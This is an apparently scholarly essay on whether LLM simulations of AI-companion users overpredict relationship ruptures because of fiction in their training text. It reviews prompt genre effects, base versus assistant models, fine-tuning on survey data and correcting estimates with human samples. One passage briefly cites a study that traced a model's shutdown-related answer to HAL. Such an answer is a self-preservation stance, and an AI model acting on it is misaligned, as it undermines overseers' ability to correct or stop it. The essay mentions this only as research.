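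Having a language model write the life story is risky because it might add drama, and even one extra sentence matters. When Cho and Koshiyama added either a favorable or an unfavorable sentence to a scenario, two models' probabilities differed by 21 and 26 points between the versions. The diary and the short story must therefore contain exactly the same facts, and human readers should check that they do.

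Formats also differ in layout, not just genre. Huang and Lee compared a casual prompt with one that looked like a formal survey record. The formal version tended to bring predictions closer to individual people's answers, but a follow-up test linked the gain mainly to presenting the facts as a list, not to the formal tone. For one of the two questions, the formal version also made Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall distribution less accurate, but not the other models'. If a survey row produces fewer ruptures than a short story, its layout may therefore be the reason. Testing a short story laid out as a list and a survey record written as paragraphs would help separate the effects of genre and layout.

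The answer format also has to stay the same. Jhang found that asking models to attach weights to several estimates raised three kinds of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using the weights to calculate the average made almost no difference, so the request itself had caused the increase.

### Comparing base models with assistants

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found that the result of comparing base models with assistants depends on the task. It used 59 questions from an American survey about the economy. In one task, the model played individual respondents, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, it stated what percentage of people would choose each answer. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, so lower is better. Predicting an even split among the four answers would score 0.582.

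| Model | Playing people, base | Playing people, assistant | Stating percentages, base | Stating percentages, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Base models were better at playing people, and assistants were generally better at stating percentages. Two of the three assistants did worse at playing people than an even spread would have. Having an assistant write 500 biographies therefore tests a different ability from asking it for a percentage, and the two tests might lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Stage two should include both tasks.

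The assistants also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%. An assistant might exaggerate the difference between companion users and pen friends too, even if science fiction had no influence. This could not explain the invented figures above, where companion users had 2 points fewer real ruptures than pen friends, because doubling that gap would give them 4 points fewer. It could explain an excess in a study where companion users actually fared worse.

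Other comparisons mostly favor base models. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting human responses in nearly every pair they tested, and that the gap had widened from one generation of Alibaba's Qwen models to the next. The post-trained models' less varied answers could not fully explain the gap. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a test closer to companionship, in which models simulated users of an AI assistant. The base model behaved somewhat more like real users than its post-trained version, but the test covered only one pair of models and one task.

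In *SimBench* (2025), base models tended to be more accurate on questions that divide people, while post-trained models tended to be more accurate where most people agree. A post-trained model may therefore do better on ruptures, which few people experience, while a base model may do better on well-being, which varies a lot.

Developers of the strongest models do not release the base versions, so this method cannot test the simulators that researchers are most likely to use. The two kinds of model also need different prompts. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave the base models an interview transcript and told the assistants to play a participant. A base model that produces fewer ruptures may only be responding to the interview format, which is itself a genre cue.

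### Comparing models from different years

If training text shapes models' forecasts about human-AI relationships, models with different training cutoffs should make different forecasts. Training data that ends in 2021 contains almost nothing by people who use today's AI companions, while data that ends in 2026 includes years of forum posts, lawsuits and news. Forum posts from contented users should lower a model's forecast of harm and coverage of suicides should raise it, so the researcher needs to know the mix before predicting a trend.

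Newer models are also more capable and have been through different post-training, and their training data may include the results of the target study. The comparison with pen friends helps again, because general improvements should affect forecasts for both relationships. A cleaner experiment would continue training one base model on text from successive years and test it after each year.

Telling a new model that the year is 2021 probably would not work, although it would take far fewer resources. Zhang and Ma had models predict people's survey answers during the COVID-19 pandemic, with and without being given the date and news of the time. For three of the four models, accuracy hardly changed. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy, for example, stayed between 76.5% and 77.0%. The models usually recognized the date in the prompt, but this did not make their predictions more accurate.

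### Looking at the training text itself

Searches of an open training corpus can show whether a model's forecasts follow the text. A researcher would take perhaps 30 kinds of relationship with known outcomes, such as marriages, friendships at work and holiday romances, and measure how often each one ends badly in the corpus. The researcher would then check whether the model exaggerates bad endings most for the same kinds of relationship as the corpus does. The labels that Wettig and colleagues gave to web pages would allow separate counts for fiction, news and blogs. Even a strong correlation would leave some doubt, because novelists might choose relationships that sound risky, and the model might forecast bad endings for those relationships without having learned to do so from the novels.

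Grosse and colleagues used attribution to trace the shutdown answer to HAL, but the method can favor passages that merely share words with the answer. Any forecast about an AI companion shares words with robot romances, so the researcher should run the same analysis on a forecast that the relationship will be happy. If robot romances rank highest there too, the ranking reflects the subject and does little to explain why the model predicted a rupture.

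Retraining is the most direct test, because it changes the suspected cause. A good design would have four versions of the training text: the ordinary text, one without stories about human-machine relationships, one without commentary on those relationships, and one without either. Other stories and commentary would replace the removed text, so that the total amount of each genre stayed the same. Researchers would train three models on each version to allow for chance, making 12 in total. At the roughly $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues paid, this would cost about $420,000.

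However, the models would be small and may simulate too poorly for their rupture rates to mean much. Post-training might also shrink or reverse the differences, as it did in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, so the researchers would have to test each model before and after post-training. For most purposes it makes sense to start with the prompts, which take few resources, and to consider retraining only if the forecasts depend on wording and genre.

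### Other explanations for the same forecasts

One confound for every method is optimism, which could hide a skew. If training text pushes the rupture forecast up by 14 points and post-training pushes it down by 14, stage one will detect no skew, and the skew may reappear when the developer releases a new version. Testing several model families helps, and so does asking for both the chance of a rupture and the chance of no rupture.

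Agreeableness can hide a skew too. Anthis and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to be more trusting than people are, and a trusting simulated user may forgive an AI companion whose personality changes overnight. Simulated people can also be too sensible. In a vaccine scenario that Zhang and Ma used, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the simulated people did. Agreeableness and good sense cancel out in a comparison of AI companions with pen friends if they reduce ruptures equally for both.

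The effect of safety training may not cancel out when predictions about AI companion users and pen friends are compared. An assistant trained to warn users about becoming dependent on AI may predict trouble for companion users but not for pen friends. This would produce the pattern that the worked comparison attributes to AI, even if the model had never been trained on fiction. Comparing base models with assistants is the best protection against this mistake, because base models have had no such training.

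Leaked results, unlike the others, make a biased simulator look accurate. A model trained on the target study could correctly predict the study's 8% result and still predict 30% for a companion app that nobody has studied.

### The fifth year

No human data yet exist to check a forecast of the fifth year with a modern chatbot, since even ChatGPT turns five only in November 2027. A simulator that predicts the first year correctly may still be wrong about the fifth. For example, two simulators would get the same score in stage one if both correctly predicted that 25% of users quit in the first year. But if one keeps the risk of quitting at 25% a year, 24% of its users remain after five years, while if the other halves the risk every year, 59% remain.

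Some checks, such as testing for internal consistency, need no human data. If a model gives a contented user an 8% chance of a rupture in each of the next five years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.92⁵, or 34%. An answer of 60% for the five years as a whole would be inconsistent with the yearly figure. It would also be inconsistent to give "a rupture and a divorce" a higher probability than "a rupture". Jhang points out that asking for such probabilities together makes the rule visible to the model, so the researcher should ask for them in separate conversations.

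Five models that Cho and Koshiyama tested broke the rule about combined events in at most 10% of cases. But when the evidence in a scenario grew steadily stronger, their probabilities moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases. Evidence builds up in the same way over the years of a long simulation.

Sensitivity to genre is even more useful at year five, because it sets a minimum for the error. If a model forecasts a 15% chance of rupture when a person's history is written as a diary and 45% when the same history is written as a short story, at least one forecast is wrong by 15 points or more, whatever the true rate is.

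A similar check varies the length of the text. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that models may estimate how much time has passed from the amount of text instead of the calendar. Their example is a user who mentions low mood ten times, which is much more worrying over ten weeks than in one conversation. A researcher could have the simulator describe the same five years in 1,000 words and in 10,000, and then describe six months in 10,000. If the number of crises depends on the number of words rather than the number of years, the simulator is pacing events as a story would.

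These checks can expose an unreliable simulator, but one that predicted a rupture for every user, in every genre and at every length, would pass them all and still be wrong. Researchers can at least measure how quickly a simulator's errors grow between the first year and the fifth by testing it on long-term studies of human relationships, such as marriages, whose results were not in its training data. For AI companions, they can archive forecasts for each of the next five years now and score them as users reach those years. The forecasts should also include the simulator's assumptions about updates and shutdowns, because the companies will have changed their products by then.

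## Can the bias be corrected?

If a simulator predicts ruptures for 30% of companion users and the real rate is 8%, a researcher can change the prompt, the model's later training, or the text used for pretraining, or can correct the finished result. Changes to the prompt or the training are meant to make simulated people behave more like real ones. Correcting the result leaves the simulated people unchanged and uses a sample of real people to estimate the simulation's error. Nobody appears to have tried any of these methods on AI companionship, so the evidence comes from surveys and experiments on other subjects.

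### Prompting with real records

Anthis and colleagues recommend prompts that include detailed records of a real person, such as interview transcripts, emails and messages. For companion users, these could be six months of diary entries or survey answers. Because such records read like factual documents, they should shift weight from stories to first-hand reports in the formula for mixing genres. They also leave the model less to fill in.

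*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* reports a test in which researchers gave GPT-4.1 the answers of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents to 258 questions from a 2025 survey, then had it answer 22 questions new to the 2026 survey as those residents would. They registered the predictions before the 2026 survey began, so the model could not have seen the results. The simulated answers ranked the questions from lowest average answer to highest in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. Two simple statistical methods reached only about 0.2.

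The spread of answers was still wrong for 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of simulated residents walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones. When asked about moving, 75% of simulated residents chose to stay in their current home, compared with 30% of real ones. The simulated people were too uniform and too settled, which has nothing to do with drama. A simulator with that fault might underestimate how many users leave their companion. The simulated people also knew too much. Only 4% knew nothing about a neighborhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of real residents. Simulated companion users might likewise know more about chatbots and their risks than real users do.

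Simulated survey participants seem to work better when they are built from people's real answers than from a bare description. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), participants built from real survey answers varied more than those built from demographic facts alone. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that simulations improved as the researchers used more of the real survey questions to build each persona. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) used existing data from a German household panel and reached about the same accuracy as projects that conducted their own interviews.

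However, more detail does not always help. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much Democrats and Republicans exaggerate each other's hostility. Qwen3.8's estimates were 20 points away from the human benchmark when it was given nine plain facts about each person, and 29 points away when it was given a written summary of the person. GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the summary.

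A diary has its own reporting bias. Ventura and Köbis recommend experience sampling, in which participants report what they are doing and feeling at moments throughout the day. If the researcher picks the moments, the record will include dull evenings that nobody would have written about.

The benefit may fade during a long simulation, as the model's own writing comes to outweigh the real diary. Zhang and Ma conclude that simulations based on personal records can approximate stable traits but are "less defensible" for change over time, which is the subject of a study of years of companionship.

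### Fine-tuning on human answers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If the examples are real people's survey answers, the model learns to match how often each answer occurs. Pretraining works the same way but uses web pages.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, using 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. The last column gives the distance between the human data and random resamples of it, which is a rough limit on how well any model can be expected to do.

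| What was new to the model | Before | After | Even spread of answers | Human data resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole study | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.203 | 0.125 |
| Only the question | 0.224 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.086 |
| Only the experimental condition | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The improvement was 71% for new conditions, 49% for new questions and 26% for new studies, so less carried over as the test moved further from the training data. (The 71% figure is for a different model from the other two.) Fine-tuning still helped a lot on new studies, because the original model had done no better than an even spread of answers. A simulation of long-term companionship would be at least as unfamiliar as a new study.

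Its accuracy at predicting individuals' answers in new studies fell slightly, from 73% to 70%. A model that reproduces the full range of answers has to produce some unusual ones, and it often assigns them to the wrong people. The formal prompts that Huang and Lee tested sometimes involved the same trade-off.

Fine-tuning can also fail badly on a new subject. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used models fine-tuned on opinion polls to estimate how many calories Americans eat per day, and the estimate was off by 181%. Fine-tuning on an earlier day's answers to the same diet question reduced the error to 7%, but reusing those answers without a model would have given an error of 8%. For two opinion questions new to the panel, models fine-tuned on the panel's earlier answers gave estimates that were off by 34% and 63%.

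*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a better result on new questions, though these came from survey families the model had trained on. About 4.5% of the model's predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics.

None of these studies tests whether the gains last for years. The Baltimore study came closest, with a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on answers from 2024. It ranked the new 2026 questions by average answer about as well as the version without fine-tuning (0.64 against 0.71). But there was almost no change in opinion to predict, since the rankings of average answers to 44 questions asked in both 2025 and 2026 correlated at 0.98.

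Fine-tuning on today's companion studies would also pass on their gaps, such as the lack of children and the loss of many heavy users.

### Changing the training text

Developers could instead remove stories about human-machine relationships before pretraining, or add accounts of ordinary ones. Anthis and colleagues point out that almost no academic researchers can train a large model from scratch, so mainly companies could use this remedy. Experiments of this kind have changed how AI characters behave, but nobody has tested whether they also change how human characters behave.

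A model trained without robot romances would still form expectations about companionship from the remaining text. In the invented example with three genres, the prompt that read like a film premise gave a rupture forecast of 69%. Removing the stories while keeping the ratio of opinion to first-hand reports gives opinion a weight of 67% and lowers the forecast to 43%. That is still more than four times the 10% rate in first-hand reports.

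Adding text has a different problem. Few real accounts of long, uneventful companionship exist, so a developer could have a language model write 100,000 diaries of people who chat with an AI companion after dinner for years and are fine. But the developer would have to decide how many of the diarists go through a rupture. If the developer picks 2%, the trained model will tend to predict about 2%, and a researcher who gets that number from a simulation will only have recovered the developer's guess. Nobody knows the true share over five years, so the invented diaries would replace one unsupported expectation with another.

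Invented diaries could do even more harm than novels. A careful researcher tries to steer the model away from fiction by writing a prompt that looks like a factual record. Invented diaries look like factual records too, so the same prompt would lead the model to draw on them. Companies that sell AI companions would also benefit from a model that expects calm outcomes.

Real accounts of human-AI relationships don't have this problem, provided they include bad outcomes. Experience sampling would produce some of these accounts, if participants agreed to publication, and so would full reports of trials in which little changed. Such accounts could improve a model's expectations about the first months of companionship, but not yet about the fifth year.

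### Correcting the result with a human sample

Hullman and colleagues argue that better prompts and fine-tuning are useful for exploration but cannot guarantee a valid result, because the errors that remain may be related to whatever the researcher is studying. They cite a demonstration in which the model was 90% accurate but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. They prefer to assume the simulator is biased and measure the bias with data from real people.

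The researcher simulates a large number of people, then recruits a smaller random sample from the same population and simulates each of its members too. The estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ ŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)

The first term is the average outcome for the N simulated people. The second is the average gap between the outcomes of the n real people, y, and those of their simulated counterparts, ŷ.

Suppose that 30% of 10,000 simulated companion users have a rupture. In a matched sample of 200 real users, 16 have one (8%), while 62 of their simulated counterparts do (31%). The gap is 8 − 31 = −23 points, so the corrected estimate is 30 − 23 = 7%.

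The answer is 7% and not 8% because the simulator predicted slightly more ruptures for the 200 than for everyone else. The formula treats this as a sign that the 200 are at slightly higher risk than average. That is reasonable only if the simulator can tell who is at risk, and if it can't, the adjustment just adds noise. Krsteski and colleagues give the variance of the estimate:

variance = Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − ŷ)/n

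They also describe a version that multiplies every simulated outcome by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 removes the simulated outcomes, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for the invented example.

| Estimate | Simulator cannot tell who is at risk | Simulator predicts all 16 real ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 real people alone | 1.9 | 1.9 |
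| Combined, weight of 1 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Combined, best weight | 1.9 (weight 0) | 1.7 (weight 0.25) |

The corrected 7% is therefore less reliable than the plain 8% from the real users. This is true even if the simulator predicts every real rupture, because it also predicts 46 that never happen. With the best weight, a simulator that good would improve the estimate as much as adding about 47 real users, and the estimate would be 7.7%.

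Results with real data are similar. Krsteski and colleagues tried four ways of simulating answers to questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the estimates were off by 35% to 86% on average. With 100 real answers and a weight of 1, they were off by 7% to 19% and no more precise than estimates from about 57 to 68 real people. With the best weight, they were off by 3% to 5% and as precise as estimates from 101 to 107 people. The best weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so most of the accuracy came from the 100 real answers.

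Wang and colleagues got worse results with simulated copies of 2,058 people, each based on hundreds of real answers. In an experiment on how wording affects choices, the copies reproduced the overall effect fairly well, but their answers had almost no correlation (0.003) with those of the people they represented. Across 12 experiments, the copies never made up for a human sample that was 10% too small.

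The correction changes only the estimate, so the simulated biographies are as dramatic as before. Even when the overall average is correct, the estimates for particular groups can be wrong. When Krsteski and colleagues corrected the overall diet estimate, the error fell for six of the seven groups they checked but rose for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. Any bias in the human sample also remains after the correction, such as the absence of people who stopped answering.

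A researcher who has real answers should use most of them for the correction rather than fine-tuning. With 1,000 answers, the error was smallest when 200 were used for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction. The same answers cannot be used for both, because a fine-tuned model will look more accurate than it is when tested on its training data.

### From six months to year five

Suppose the 8% and the 31% in the example both describe the first six months, and the simulator predicts a rupture for 60% of users within five years. Subtracting the same 23 points gives 37%. The real rate at six months was about a quarter of the simulated rate, and applying that ratio instead gives 15%. Both methods fit the six-month data perfectly, so those data can't be used to choose between them.

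The error may also change by year five, because the remaining users and the products will be different and the simulator will have fewer first-hand accounts to draw on.

Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they applied a correction from one survey sample to another. They note that this requires the relationship between human and simulated answers to be stable. They had no human answers to those questions from the second sample, so they could not check the corrected estimates. A researcher with six months of data likewise cannot check corrected estimates for year five. The correction has to be measured again each year, so using it still requires a long human study.

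### Should researchers simulate in the meantime?

Anthis and colleagues favor simulation for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. The Baltimore results support one such use, choosing which questions to include when space in a questionnaire is limited. The simulations predicted fairly well which new questions would separate city from county residents (0.88) and employed from unemployed people (0.57). This could be valuable for a five-year study of companionship, because if researchers leave a question out of the first survey, they can't later measure where people started.

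Wu and colleagues argue that social simulations should explain patterns and suggest hypotheses rather than predict outcomes. They point to Thomas Schelling's work on segregation, which showed how simple rules can produce divided neighborhoods, though it didn't reproduce any actual city. They advise researchers to claim only general, group-level patterns when simulated people vary too little.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* lists weaknesses that matter especially over long periods, including unstable personalities and a failure to form realistic habits. In one study it cites, GPT-4's rating for human-likeness fell from 51% after three turns of conversation to 13% after twenty. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the paper proposes ways to improve simulations rather than rejecting them.

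The best argument for using only longer human studies comes from Ventura and Köbis, although they do not discuss simulation. They expect the effects of AI relationships to be subtle and slow, and some users may not notice that they are relying on an AI more and more. If users don't notice an effect, they don't write about it, and a model can't learn it from their writing, though logs of what people do could reveal it.

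The two sides disagree mainly about how much harm a bad hypothesis does. Testing for a dramatic rupture that turns out to be rare wastes a few questions. Failing to ask about something does more harm, and a simulator that has learned from films may suggest jealousy and heartbreak but never boredom. Researchers who use simulations to plan a study should therefore use interviews with real users to add to the simulator's list of outcomes, and should not drop a question because its simulated results were dull. Published simulations can also do harm if people mistake them for findings about real users, and they may end up in the training data of later models.

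### Why keep the fiction?

Anthis and colleagues' argument for exploratory simulation is also a reason to leave stories in the training text. Studies of real users include no one who has grown old with an AI companion, and most are too small to catch rare outcomes. Fiction writers have imagined some of these situations in detail, such as what happens to a companion after its owner dies. A model trained without such stories might not bring these situations up.

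Fiction is a poor guide to how often things happen, and it can also get their causes wrong. For example, none of the best-known stories about human-AI relationships ends with a software update. A researcher can use a story-like prompt to collect possible outcomes, then use human data to estimate how often each one occurs. De Freitas and colleagues did something similar without a simulator in their experiment based on *Her*.
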